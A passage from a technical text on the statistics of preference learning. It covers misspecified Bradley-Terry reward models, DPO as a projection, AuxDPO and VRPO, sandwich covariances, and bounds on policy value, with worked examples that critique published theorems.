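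The fitted rewards do not always depend this strongly on which pairs are compared. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and one label in ten flips at random. If annotators compare only neighbouring responses, the fitted gap between the best and the worst is 1.55. If nearly all comparisons are between the best and the worst, it is 1.42. Both gaps are well short of the true gap of 2, but both fits rank the responses correctly.

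### An approximation for small log-odds

The score equation rarely has a solution in closed form, but a simple approximation works if annotators are never far from evenly split. Near zero, σ(t) is ½ + t/4, with an error of order t³. Let g be the log-odds of a pair. Substituting the approximation for both p and the fitted probability turns the score equation into Σ w (g − θ†·z) z ≈ 0, so that

θ† ≈ ( Σ w z zᵀ )⁻¹ Σ w g z.

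This is weighted least squares, with the log-odds as the outcome and the shares of comparisons as weights. Xing's Proposition 2 gives the version with one free score per response and shows that its error shrinks as the cube of the largest log-odds. The divergence also simplifies to about (g − fitted gap)²/8 per pair. In Xing's Chatbot Arena data, this formula overestimates the misfit by only about 12%, even with log-odds as large as about 1.8.

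The approximation also explains Xing's example of uneven attention, in which the fit ranks B above A although every majority is right. In that example, the log-odds are t for A over B, t for A over C, and 5t for B over C, for some small t. Around the loop from A to B to C and back, they sum to t + 5t − t = 5t instead of zero. Least squares spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs in inverse proportion to how often annotators compared them. With equal counts, it subtracts 5t/3 from each log-odds around the loop. The fitted gap of A over B is then t − 5t/3 = −2t/3, so B ranks above A.

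If more than half of the comparisons are between A and B and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the A-B pair absorbs less than t and A comes first. The reward class here is unrestricted, so adding features would not help.

### A worked example with three responses

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly and only the reward class is misspecified. A single prompt has three responses with true rewards (1, 2, 0), so response 2 is best and response 3 is worst. The class contains the rewards (α, −α, 0) for every number α. No member fits, because each puts response 3 halfway between the other two.

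The fitted gaps are 2α for response 1 over 2, α for 1 over 3, and −α for 2 over 3. The true gaps are −1, 1 and 2. Writing w₁₂, w₁₃ and w₂₃ for the shares of comparisons, the score equation is

2w₁₂ [σ(−1) − σ(2α)] + w₁₃ [σ(1) − σ(α)] − w₂₃ [σ(2) − σ(−α)] = 0.

Because the shares are equal and σ(−α) = 1 − σ(α), this reduces to σ(2α) + σ(α) = 0.694. The solution is α = −0.43, since σ(−0.85) + σ(−0.43) is about 0.299 + 0.395. The fitted reward correctly ranks response 2 highest.

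Now suppose that 90% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, with 5% on each of the other pairs. The equation becomes 0.1σ(2α) + 0.95σ(α) = 0.691, which gives α = 0.60, since 0.1 × 0.769 + 0.95 × 0.646 is about 0.691. The fitted model now ranks response 1 first and the best response last.

| Choice | True probability | Fitted, equal shares | Fitted, 90% on 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 27% | 30% | 77% |
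| 1 over 3 | 73% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 over 3 | 88% | 60% | 35% |

Neither fit orders all three pairs correctly. The class can place response 1 above 3 only by also placing 3 above 2. When 90% of the comparisons are between 1 and 3, maximum likelihood orders that pair correctly. If the remaining comparisons are split equally between the other two pairs, the sign of α changes once comparisons between 1 and 3 make up about 65% of the data. A data collector could move α anywhere between −2 and 1 by choosing the three shares freely.

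Least squares gives −0.50 and 0.61 for the two datasets, close to the exact values even though the log-odds go up to 2.

The approximation error ε is the same for both datasets because its definition does not involve the data. The member with the smallest maximum error has α = −½ and an error of 0.75. By the same measure, the two limits have errors of 0.79 and 1.30. A greedy policy loses no reward on the first dataset and one unit on the second, however many labels annotators provide. Poor coverage does not explain this loss, because the coverage coefficient Λ of the best response, with v = 0, is below 1 for both datasets. The bound for correct models would therefore imply a vanishing loss.

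The model also fits the lopsided dataset better than the balanced one. Its average divergence at the limit is 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the balanced dataset, because the model does fairly well on the pair that dominates the lopsided data.

### Direct preference optimization as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues designed the example to study direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. It starts from the penalised RLHF objective, with weight β on the divergence from the reference policy π_ref. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the best policy π satisfies

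r(x,a) = β log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, the one for which it would be optimal. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and maximises it over policies.

A language model with d parameters cannot represent every distribution, because the number of possible prompts and responses is far larger than d. Its implicit rewards therefore form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO projects the true reward onto this surface, using the same count-weighted divergence as above. DPO is thus maximum likelihood with a reward class determined by the policy class.

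In the three-response example, the policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. The implicit rewards are (α, −α, 0) up to a constant, with α = βθ. With β = 1, training on the balanced dataset raises the expected true reward from 1 to 1.17, while training on the lopsided one lowers it to 0.87. Because the uniform reference policy covers all three responses, Gopalan and colleagues conclude that even full coverage does not ensure that DPO finds the best policy.

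The paper contrasts this with RLHF, whose best small step in this example, if the policy stays close to the reference, corresponds to α = −½ and raises the expected reward. But this comparison assumes that RLHF has already learned the true reward. If the reward model were also restricted to (α, −α, 0), it would make the same projection error before policy optimization began. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise finds that how RLHF compares with DPO depends on what is misspecified.

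The counts do less harm when the pairs are drawn from the reference policy. Suppose the draws are independent, the log-odds are small, and the trained policy stays close to the reference. Minimising the squared error over these pairs then gives the same parameter as the RLHF step. In the example, a uniform reference policy produces equal counts, and both formulas give −½.

The lopsided counts would come from a policy that produces response 2 only once in 37 draws and the others equally often. For a reference policy like that, a small positive α is the right step, because it mostly moves probability from response 3 to response 1. The expected reward falls in the example because DPO updates a different policy from the one that the comparison counts match.

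### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a correction that adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response. Unconstrained offsets could fit the comparisons by themselves and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not affect the RLHF step if added to the reward. Formally, δ(x,a) ∇log π_ref(a|x) must average to zero over prompts and responses sampled from π_ref, where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters.

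In the three-response example, this forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. The true reward then splits in exactly one way, as (1, 2, 0) = (−½, ½, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0), where the first part is the implicit reward with α = −½ and the second is the offset. The enlarged class contains the true reward, so the limit no longer depends on the counts, as long as the compared pairs connect all three responses. Their Proposition 9 proves the general version for large β, up to an arbitrarily small error.

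The practical algorithm departs from this argument by using two offsets for each recorded pair and estimating the constraint from the training data. If the model has more parameters than there are offsets and the gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies that constraint exactly, and the algorithm reduces to ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact constraint with a penalty, so any gain for those models must come from offsets that violate the constraint slightly.

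The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. The training data was either part of the benchmark or UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25% of questions correctly before fine-tuning. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27% correctly with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro questions, it answered 47% correctly with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO.

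A further experiment varied the share of parameters that training could change. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only a small adapter or the last layer was trainable. This fits an explanation based on misspecification, since a smaller policy class can express fewer rewards and should be more misspecified. But the evidence is indirect, because the true reward behind these labels is unknown and the experiments compare algorithms on fixed training sets instead of changing how often each kind of pair appears.

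### What consistency still means

An estimator is normally called consistent if it converges to the truth. In a review of White's later book, Shalizi describes a weaker sense for wrong models, in which the estimator converges to the best approximation to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. White (1982) warns that this limit may not be the quantity of interest. In reward learning, the annotators determine the choice probabilities p, the analyst determines the model class, and the data collector determines the weights w, which partly define which approximation is best.

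Bayesian estimation has the same limit. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers a user's weights on several known rewards from pairwise choices, and shows that under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the minimiser of the expected log-loss. This minimiser is the true parameter only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. A narrow posterior therefore shows that the limit is estimated precisely, but the limit may be far from the truth.

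An analyst can choose the weights instead of leaving them to the data collector. In the three-response example, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its pair's frequency balances the lopsided dataset, and α returns to −0.43. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a model's score through an unweighted least-squares projection of the log-odds over all pairs of models, so the target gives every pair equal weight regardless of how often each was compared.

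This is practical for a few dozen language models that are compared repeatedly. It is much harder for reward learning, where most pairs of responses occur only once and the analyst would have to model how they entered the dataset. Fixed weights also do not correct the misspecification. With equal weights, the best fit in the three-response class still ranks the worst response above the second best.

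## How a finite sample varies around that limit

With n comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ differs from its limit θ† by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, whether or not the model is correct. A wrong model changes the size of this error and makes the usual standard errors unreliable. Some estimators have a smaller error, but they converge to the same limit.

### The sandwich covariance

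For a single comparison, the gradient of the loss at θ† is −(y − q)z, where q = σ(θ†·z) is the fitted probability at the limit. The score equation makes the average of this gradient zero. Let G be its covariance, and let H be the average curvature (second derivative) of the loss at θ†. If p is again the true choice probability and w the pair's share of comparisons, then

H = Σ w q(1−q) z zᵀ and G = Σ w [ p(1−p) + (p−q)² ] z zᵀ.

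The first part of G comes from the randomness of the labels. The second comes from the random selection of pairs, because a sample with more pairs on which the model errs in one direction shifts the estimate in that direction.

At θ̂ the gradient of the sample loss is zero. Near θ† that gradient is roughly its value at θ† plus H(θ̂ − θ†), so

θ̂ − θ† ≈ −H⁻¹ × (average gradient at θ† over the sample).

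The average of n independent gradients has covariance G/n, which gives

Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. Standard logistic regression software reports H⁻¹/n instead, which is right if G = H. The difference between the two matrices is

G − H = Σ w (p − q)(1 − 2q) z zᵀ.

A correct model has p = q on every pair, so the difference is zero. A wrong model can also give G = H, but only by coincidence. This happens in the example of responses with one, two and three paragraphs when annotators compare all pairs equally often. The limit is then a constant reward, so q is ½ on every pair and G = H, even though two of the model's three choice probabilities are off by 23 percentage points.

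The formula also shows that the usual standard errors are too small when the fitted model is overconfident and too large when it is underconfident. For a pair with a fitted probability of 99% and a true one of 80%, the gradient varies about 20 times as much as the model implies.

The effect is milder in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues when 90% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. H is 0.253 and G is 0.292, so after 1,000 comparisons the standard error of α is 0.068, whereas the usual formula gives 0.063. The corrected 95% interval, about 0.60 ± 0.13, is valid for the limit, but every value in it ranks the best response last.

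All this assumes independent comparisons. If several pairs come from one ranking, as in InstructGPT's data, the analyst has to add up the gradients within each ranking before computing G. For such data, the usual standard errors can be wrong even if every pair follows Bradley-Terry.

### The effective dimension

The same approximation gives the expected excess loss, meaning how much worse θ̂ predicts new choices than θ† does:

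E[ℓ(θ̂)] − ℓ(θ†) ≈ trace(H⁻¹G) / (2n).

Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, call this trace the effective dimension, d_eff. Under a correct model, H⁻¹G is the identity matrix, so d_eff equals d, the number of features. In the three-response example, d is 1, and d_eff is 1.16 for the lopsided dataset and 0.97 for the balanced one. A wrong model can therefore make the estimate slightly less noisy than d suggests.

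If no fitted gap at θ† exceeds M, then (y − q)² is at most e^M q(1−q) for either label, so d_eff is at most e^M d. This bound is 7.4d at M = 2 and 148d at M = 5, but d_eff approaches it only if annotators nearly always contradict the model's most confident predictions.

### Bounds for a finite number of comparisons

The formulas above are limits as n grows with d fixed, so they do not show how large n must be for the approximation to be accurate. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) reports that classical finite-sample corrections fail to give valid p-values when the number of features is comparable to n. This is a practical concern with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B.

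Ostrovskii and Bach give a bound that does not require a correct model. Let S be the average of z zᵀ, as in Lemma 3.1, and let ρ be the smallest number for which ρH is at least S in every direction. If the features and gradients have light tails and n exceeds a multiple of ρ·d·d_eff, then with probability 1 − δ the excess loss is at most of order d_eff·log(1/δ)/n. A somewhat stronger tail condition reduces the required n to the larger of ρ·d_eff and d·log d, up to further logarithmic factors.

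The number ρ replaces the 1/κ of the earlier bounds and is never larger. It depends on the average curvature over the data instead of the smallest curvature the class allows. If feature differences are normally distributed, ρ grows at most as the cube of the typical fitted gap, while 1/κ grows exponentially with the largest gap.

*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) improves these results. Let B be the larger of e ≈ 2.7 and the root-mean-square fitted gap at the limit, and let e^−t be the allowed probability of failure. The table omits constants and powers of log B.

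| Result | Comparisons needed | Excess loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrovskii and Bach, normal features | B⁸·d·t | B³·d·t / n |
| Chardon and colleagues, any choice probabilities | B(d + Bt) | (d + Bt) / n |
| Chardon and colleagues, correct model | B(d + t) | (d + t) / n |

A wrong model therefore introduces an extra factor of B, but only in the term with t. For d = 4,096, B = 5 and a failure probability of 0.7% (t = 5), d + Bt is half a percent larger than d + t. Chardon and colleagues also construct a misspecified problem with normal features where the dependence on B cannot be improved, except by logarithmic factors.

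Their theorem requires feature differences to be "regular", meaning that they have light tails, that not too many pairs have fitted gaps near zero, and that the pairs with small gaps still vary enough in every other direction. The last condition matters because, as with κ, pairs with nearly certain outcomes carry little information about the parameters. With light tails alone, an exponential dependence on B is unavoidable. The steep factor 1/κ in the earlier bounds thus partly reflects a worst case that well-spread data avoid. Whether a language model's internal features are regular in this sense is an empirical question.

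These guarantees are agnostic, meaning that they do not assume realizability and they compare the learner with the best member of its class. *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance* (2023) provides the corresponding confidence sets for θ†, and their size also depends on the effective dimension. None of the results bounds the distance from θ† to the true reward.

### Variance-reduced preference optimization

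An estimator can have a smaller variance than maximum likelihood and still converge to θ†. Ye and colleagues construct one, called variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), for cases where the policy that generated the responses is known. The learner can then sample any number of additional unlabeled response pairs.

VRPO first trains an auxiliary model p_η, which predicts choices and may be larger than the reward model or not based on rewards at all. It then fits the reward by minimising a loss with three terms:

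- the ordinary loss on the recorded labels;
- minus the loss on the same pairs, averaged over the labels that p_η predicts;
- plus the loss on new pairs from the reference policy for the same prompts, again averaged over the labels that p_η predicts.

If the recorded pairs also came from the reference policy, the second and third terms cancel on average. The expected loss then equals the ordinary expected loss, so θ† still minimizes it, however poor p_η is.

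With linear rewards and a single prompt, the recorded data enter the corrected loss only through the sum of (y − p_η)z. The correction replaces the misfit (p − q)² in G with at most (p − p_η)², so it lowers the variance if the auxiliary model predicts choices better than the fitted Bradley-Terry model does. A perfect auxiliary model leaves only the label noise p(1−p). In the three-response example, this reduces the variance of α by 15% for the balanced dataset and by 24% for the lopsided one. The estimates from the lopsided dataset still center on 0.60, where the greedy policy loses one unit of reward.

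Ye and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 6.2) that the covariance of the ordinary estimator exceeds that of VRPO by a positive semidefinite matrix divided by n, which is the gain from VRPO, plus two error terms. One shrinks as n^−3/2. The other is proportional to the squared error of p_η divided by n, so it is of the same order as the gain unless p_η becomes accurate. The gain is zero if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, because there is no misfit to remove.

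Theorem 6.1 states that VRPO is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the correct parameter if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model p_η is correct. This holds only when the reward model is also correct. If the assumed reference policy is wrong and p_η is correct, VRPO minimises the expected loss over pairs drawn from the wrong policy, which usually shifts the limit if the reward model is also wrong.

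The main experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Depending on the sampling temperature, the judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78–81% of the time (77–81% in the paper's text). It preferred them to those of the strongest baseline, a robust DPO variant called Dr. DPO, 53–64% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, VRPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 93.0% against the model before preference training, and Dr. DPO had 92.2%.

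These results favour the algorithm, but they are weak evidence for the variance explanation. A direct test would train models with both methods on many resampled datasets and compare how much the results vary. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the recorded responses, so the second and third terms need not cancel, and VRPO may have converged to a different limit from the ordinary loss. The experiment used a hinge loss, which has a kink, whereas the theorems require a twice-differentiable loss.

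### From lower variance to a better policy

Theorem 6.3 carries the result over to policy value. Let J(θ) be the expected true reward of the policy that θ induces, and R(θ) its suboptimality. Up to terms of order n^−3/2, the theorem states that

E[R(θ̂)] = R(θ†) − ½ trace( Cov(θ̂) ∇²J(θ†) ).

(The printed theorem omits the ½, which appears in its proof.) The first term, the suboptimality at the limit, is the same for VRPO and the ordinary estimator, and more data do not reduce it. VRPO can improve only the second term.

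The proof assumes that θ† maximises J over the class. This makes the gradient of J vanish at θ† and ensures that variance can only hurt. But if the model is wrong, there is no general reason why the parameter that best predicts the recorded choices should also maximise reward. Without the assumption, the expansion has another term:

E[R(θ̂)] ≈ R(θ†) − ∇J(θ†)·E[θ̂ − θ†] − ½ trace( Cov(θ̂) ∇²J(θ†) ).

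The maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression has a bias of order 1/n, the same order as its variance, so neither of the last two terms is negligible relative to the other. We can calculate both for the balanced three-response dataset, with a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a perfect auxiliary model.

| Quantity | Ordinary estimator | VRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of α | −0.59/n | −0.55/n |
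| Variance of α | 2.22/n | 1.88/n |
| Change in expected reward due to bias | +0.26/n | +0.24/n |
| Change in expected reward due to variance | +0.14/n | +0.12/n |

The bias and the variance both raise the expected reward, and the bias has almost twice the effect. The bias raises it by moving probability towards the best response, and the variance raises it because J curves upwards at the limit. The ordinary estimator therefore does better than VRPO, contrary to the theorem's conclusion, but only by about 0.00004 at n = 1,000, while the suboptimality at the limit is 0.83.

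Part of that 0.83 comes from the divergence penalty, which J leaves out. Even with the correct reward, the penalised policy would earn 1.58 instead of the maximum of 2. Ye and colleagues state that the fixed term is zero under a correct model, but this holds only if the value includes the penalty or the policy is trained without one. If we include the penalty in the value, VRPO does better in this example, with an expected loss relative to the limit of 0.26/n compared with 0.31/n.

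The paper's supplement describes the assumption about θ† as restrictive and gives a Theorem 3′ without it. Theorem 3′ adds a bias term and states that it is no larger for VRPO than for the ordinary estimator. The proof derives the bias from the variance alone and leaves out the correlation between the gradient and the curvature across pairs, which is zero under a correct model but usually not under a wrong one.

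That omission can reverse the comparison. Suppose the reference policy produces responses 1 and 3 with probability 40% each and response 2 with probability 20%. Half of the informative comparisons are then between 1 and 3, and each of the other two pairs accounts for a quarter. In the ordinary estimator, the two sources of bias nearly cancel, leaving a bias of −0.09/n. VRPO removes one of the sources, which leaves a larger bias of −0.26/n. Theorem 3′ still assumes that lower variance means lower suboptimality, which may not be true away from a maximum of J.

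The variance reduction in Theorem 6.2 still holds, but the improvement in policy value depends on an assumption that misspecification tends to violate. VRPO is most likely to help when d is large relative to n, because sampling error can then be as large as the error that remains in the limit.

### Intervals for projected scores

The sandwich covariance gives confidence intervals for θ†, which depends on the counts. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* gives intervals for the equal-weight projection of the log-odds between language models, averaged over prompts.

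The obvious method is to train a flexible model to predict choice probabilities and then project its predicted log-odds. However, errors in the predictions carry over into the scores, and standard intervals ignore them. The paper's estimator, DMLRank, adds a correction based on the recorded labels. For the log-odds of a single pair, with predicted probability p̂, a correction of this kind is

(y − p̂) / ( p̂(1−p̂) ),

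averaged over labelled comparisons, each weighted by the inverse of its probability of being labelled. If the true probability is 80% and the model predicts 70%, the uncorrected log-odds are 0.85 instead of 1.39. The correction averages 0.1/0.21 = 0.48 and brings the estimate to 1.32, which cuts the error from 0.54 to 0.06. In general, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the prediction error. If the predictions improve fast enough as data accumulate, it becomes negligible beside the sampling noise, and the usual normal intervals are valid.

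The predictions can come from any machine-learning method, including a language model acting as a judge, and Bradley-Terry need not hold. But every pair of models must have some chance of receiving a label on every kind of prompt, and for a given prompt, that chance must not depend on what the annotator would have chosen.

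## How model error enters the bound on policy value

As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted reward parameter converges to a limit θ†. Suppose some member of the reward class is within ε of the true reward everywhere. A policy that is optimal for that member loses at most 2ε in value, but a policy that is optimal for the reward at θ† can lose many times more, because the learner fits the reward on one set of responses and the policy may depend on its values at quite different ones.

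### Linear rewards within ε of the truth

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the linear class contains a weight vector θ_ε whose rewards are within ε of the true rewards for every response. We can then repeat the proof of Lemma 3.1 with θ_ε in place of the true parameter.

The two responses in a pair can be off by ε in opposite directions, so a reward gap under θ_ε is off by at most 2ε. The slope of the logistic function is never above ¼, so the choice probability q_ε that θ_ε predicts differs from the true p by at most ε/2. The gradient of the expected loss at θ_ε is

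∇ℓ(θ_ε) = −Σ w ( p − q_ε ) z.

Under a correct model this is zero. Here the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its length to ε/2, in the norm that matches S. Let Δ = θ† − θ_ε. Since θ† minimises a loss whose curvature is at least κ,

κ ‖Δ‖²_S ≤ −∇ℓ(θ_ε)·Δ ≤ (ε/2) ‖Δ‖_S, and therefore ‖Δ‖_S ≤ ε/(2κ).

With n comparisons, the gradient at θ_ε also contains sampling noise, which adds the same term as in Lemma 3.1.

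Two steps lead from the weights to policy value. Scoring π⋆ and π̂ with θ_ε instead of the true reward changes the difference between them by at most 2ε. What remains is at most the error in the weights times a coverage coefficient. With probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ Λ · [ (C/κ) √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + ε/(2κ) ] + 2ε.

For the greedy policy, Λ has to be ‖φ_π⋆ − φ_π̂‖_{S⁻¹}, so the data must cover both the optimal policy and the learned one. For a pessimistic policy, the data only need to cover π⋆, up to a factor of 2, if the policy's confidence set is wide enough to contain θ_ε.

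If we ignore C and δ, the two terms in the bracket are equal at n = 4d/ε². For 4,096 features and ε = 0.05, that is about 6.6 million comparisons. Beyond that point, most of the bound comes from model error, which more comparisons of the same kind do not reduce.

The factor 1/(2κ) grows quickly with the largest allowed reward gap M, but part of that growth comes from the proof. Where the logistic curve is flat, the loss has little curvature, but an error in the reward gap also changes the choice probability very little. The derivation above uses the smallest slope to bound the curvature and the largest slope to bound the change in choice probability. If ε is small enough that the slopes barely change between θ_ε and θ†, we can weight each pair by its own slope, and the bound on ‖Δ‖_S improves to ε/√κ.

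| Largest gap M | 1/(2κ) | 1/√κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 75 | 12 |

The second column has roughly the right order of magnitude. Suppose there is a single feature with weight 5, and that 99% of the compared pairs differ by 0.016 in that feature and the other 1% differ by 1. If the true gap exceeds the modelled one by 2ε on every pair, the error ‖Δ‖_S is about 6ε for small ε, which is half the table's bound at M = 5.

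### A small error that costs a lot

The coverage coefficient can do more damage than κ. The following example has one prompt, five responses and two features.

| Response | Features | Reward under θ_ε = (0.6, 0.2) | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a2 | (0, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| a3 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
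| a4 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The weights (0.6, 0.2) are within 0.04 of the true reward on every response, so the approximation error ε is at most 0.04. Annotators compare a1 with a0 and a2 with a0 equally often. The true reward gaps are 0.02 and 0.06, which the weights (0.2, 0.6) reproduce exactly, so maximum likelihood converges to those weights. The greedy policy then chooses a4 instead of a3 and loses 0.4, ten times the bound on ε.

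The compared pairs differ by only a tenth of a unit in one feature, while the policy has to choose between responses a full unit apart. An error of 0.04 in a compared gap therefore becomes an error of 0.4 in a weight. In the notation of the bound, ‖Δ‖_S is 0.04 and the coverage coefficient is 20. The worst-case formula gives a bound of about 2.1 on the loss, which is far too loose here, but it correctly indicates that 2ε = 0.08 is too small a bound. The error can't be detected from the fit, which predicts every choice probability in the dataset perfectly.

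### Where the error has to be small

The derivation uses ε twice, for different responses. The term ε/(2κ) depends only on the compared pairs, and only on the root-mean-square error in their choice probabilities. The final 2ε depends only on the responses that π⋆ and π̂ pick. We can therefore replace the single ε with two quantities:

- e_data, the root-mean-square error of θ_ε's reward gaps over the compared pairs, which enters as Λ·e_data/(4κ);
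- e_policy, the average amount by which θ_ε undervalues π⋆'s responses plus the average amount by which it overvalues π̂'s, which enters without a multiplier.

Any member of the class can serve as θ_ε, so the bound holds for the member that makes the total smallest. In the example, the weights (0.6, 0.2) have no error on a3 and a4, but the coverage coefficient of 20 magnifies their error on the compared pairs. The weights (0.2, 0.6) have no error on the compared pairs and an error of 0.4 on each of a3 and a4, which the coefficient does not magnify. With the actual weight error of 0.04 instead of its worst case, both choices give a bound of 0.8 on the loss.

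An analyst who tests a reward model's predictions on held-out comparisons from the same dataset learns something about e_data but little about e_policy, because further training moves the policy towards responses that the dataset may hardly contain.

### A published bound without the multiplier

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study nearly the same setting. Choices follow Bradley-Terry, the true reward is within ε of a linear class, and the learner maximises fitted reward with the usual divergence penalty, weighted by β. Their Theorem 6.1 states that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the suboptimality is at most

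D + (a constant) · Λ_R √(d/n) + 2ε.

Here D is the loss due to the divergence penalty, and Λ_R is the largest coverage coefficient of any feature vector of length 1. Model error adds only 2ε to the bound, and this term is not multiplied by a coverage or curvature factor.

The appendix proof of Theorem 6.1 splits the error of the fitted reward into two parts. The distance from the true reward to θ_ε contributes 2ε. The distance from θ_ε to the fitted reward is bounded by citing the paper's Theorem 4.1, which assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. Theorem 4.1 relies on Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues, where the parameter being estimated generated the labels. In Theorem 6.1 the labels come from the true reward, which is outside the class, so the estimator converges to θ† instead of θ_ε. The proof omits the distance between θ† and θ_ε, which we bounded by ε/(2κ).

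Theorem 6.1 is false as stated, because the five-response example meets its assumptions and contradicts its conclusion. Take the case where the reference policy is uniform, β = 0.01, and the policy class has one feature per response, so that it contains the best penalised policy. D is then at most 0.01 × log 5, or about 0.016. With unlimited data, the theorem limits the suboptimality to about 0.10, but the learned policy puts almost all its probability on a4, and its suboptimality is 0.4. Adding a term of order Λ_R·ε/κ to the bound corrects the theorem.

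### Whether DPO escapes the error

The same paper gives a more favourable result for DPO. In Theorem 6.2, model error contributes the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β·KL(π_θ‖π_β), where π_β is the best policy under the penalised objective and π_θ is its best approximation in the policy class. Nika and colleagues conclude that if β shrinks as 1/√n and the divergence stays bounded, DPO's extra error disappears as data accumulate, while the 2ε term for RLHF remains.

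The section containing the theorem starts by assuming that the policy class contains π_β, which makes the divergence zero. The conclusion then holds because DPO's implicit reward can match the true one, so DPO fits a correct model while RLHF fits a wrong one. DPO's advantage comes from its richer class, and RLHF would share it if its reward model were equally rich.

If the policy class does not contain π_β, a smaller β does not remove the error. For any policy π, β·KL(π‖π_β) is exactly how much lower the value of π is than that of π_β under the penalised objective. As β falls, π_β concentrates on the best response and the divergence usually grows about as fast as 1/β. In an example with two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0, the policy class contains only the uniform policy, which is also the reference. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 then raises the divergence from 4.3 to 49 and the gap in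 value from 0.43 to 0.49.

The proof of Theorem 6.2 also assumes that DPO converges to π_θ. The three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues shows that this does not always hold. The 2ε alternative fails as well. If the policy uses the same two features as the reward in the five-response example, DPO fits the implicit reward (0.2, 0.6) and loses the same 0.4.

### Which method wins

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* avoids these difficulties by comparing the methods with unlimited data. It draws the pairs from the reference policy, includes the divergence penalty in the value, and considers whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains π_β.

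| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Both methods find the best policy |
| Correct | Wrong | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| Wrong | Correct | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same implicit rewards as the reward class | Equal |
| Wrong | Wrong, and one class of rewards contains the other | Either can win |

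In each of these results, the better method is the one with the more useful reward, because both methods return the best policy in the class for their own reward, which is fitted in RLHF and implicit in DPO. The paper measures a reward's usefulness by the mean squared error of its reward gaps on pairs drawn from the policy it leads to, which fits the role of e_policy above.

The paper also considers online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy as it trains. Online DPO can beat both offline methods when the reward and policy classes are equivalent and both wrong, because the new pairs make the implicit reward more accurate on the responses the policy produces. The paper also gives an example in which only the policy class is wrong and online DPO does worse than RLHF.

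The paper's experiments tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing reward model serving as the true reward. Training only the last block and the output layer weakened the reward class, and freezing the first half of the blocks weakened the policy class. RLHF did better with the weak policy class and DPO did better with the weak reward class, as predicted. With both weak, the two methods performed differently, which the paper attributes to a particularly poor reward model. This last result is a weak test of the theory, which allows either method to win in that case unless the classes are equivalent.

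Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. The original InstructGPT work used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion. That might suggest that the reward class fails more often, but the policy also has a harder function to represent. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so at each step it has to anticipate the reward of every possible continuation. For each partial response, the best penalised policy depends on

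β log E[ e^(reward/β) ],

averaged over continuations from the reference policy. This can be a complicated function of the text so far even if the reward is linear in simple features.

The complication can also increase the amount of data needed when both classes are correct. In a constructed task with two tokens, the reward depends on only k of d features at the first token, while the matching policy depends on all d. The paper proves that a reward learner can reach an error of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. This reward learner searches over sets of k features, which is usually impractical. A practical version has a proven rate of √(k log(d)/n), which is smaller than d/n only while n is below about d²/(k log d). With 4,096 features and k = 10, that threshold is roughly 200,000 comparisons.

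### Neural networks

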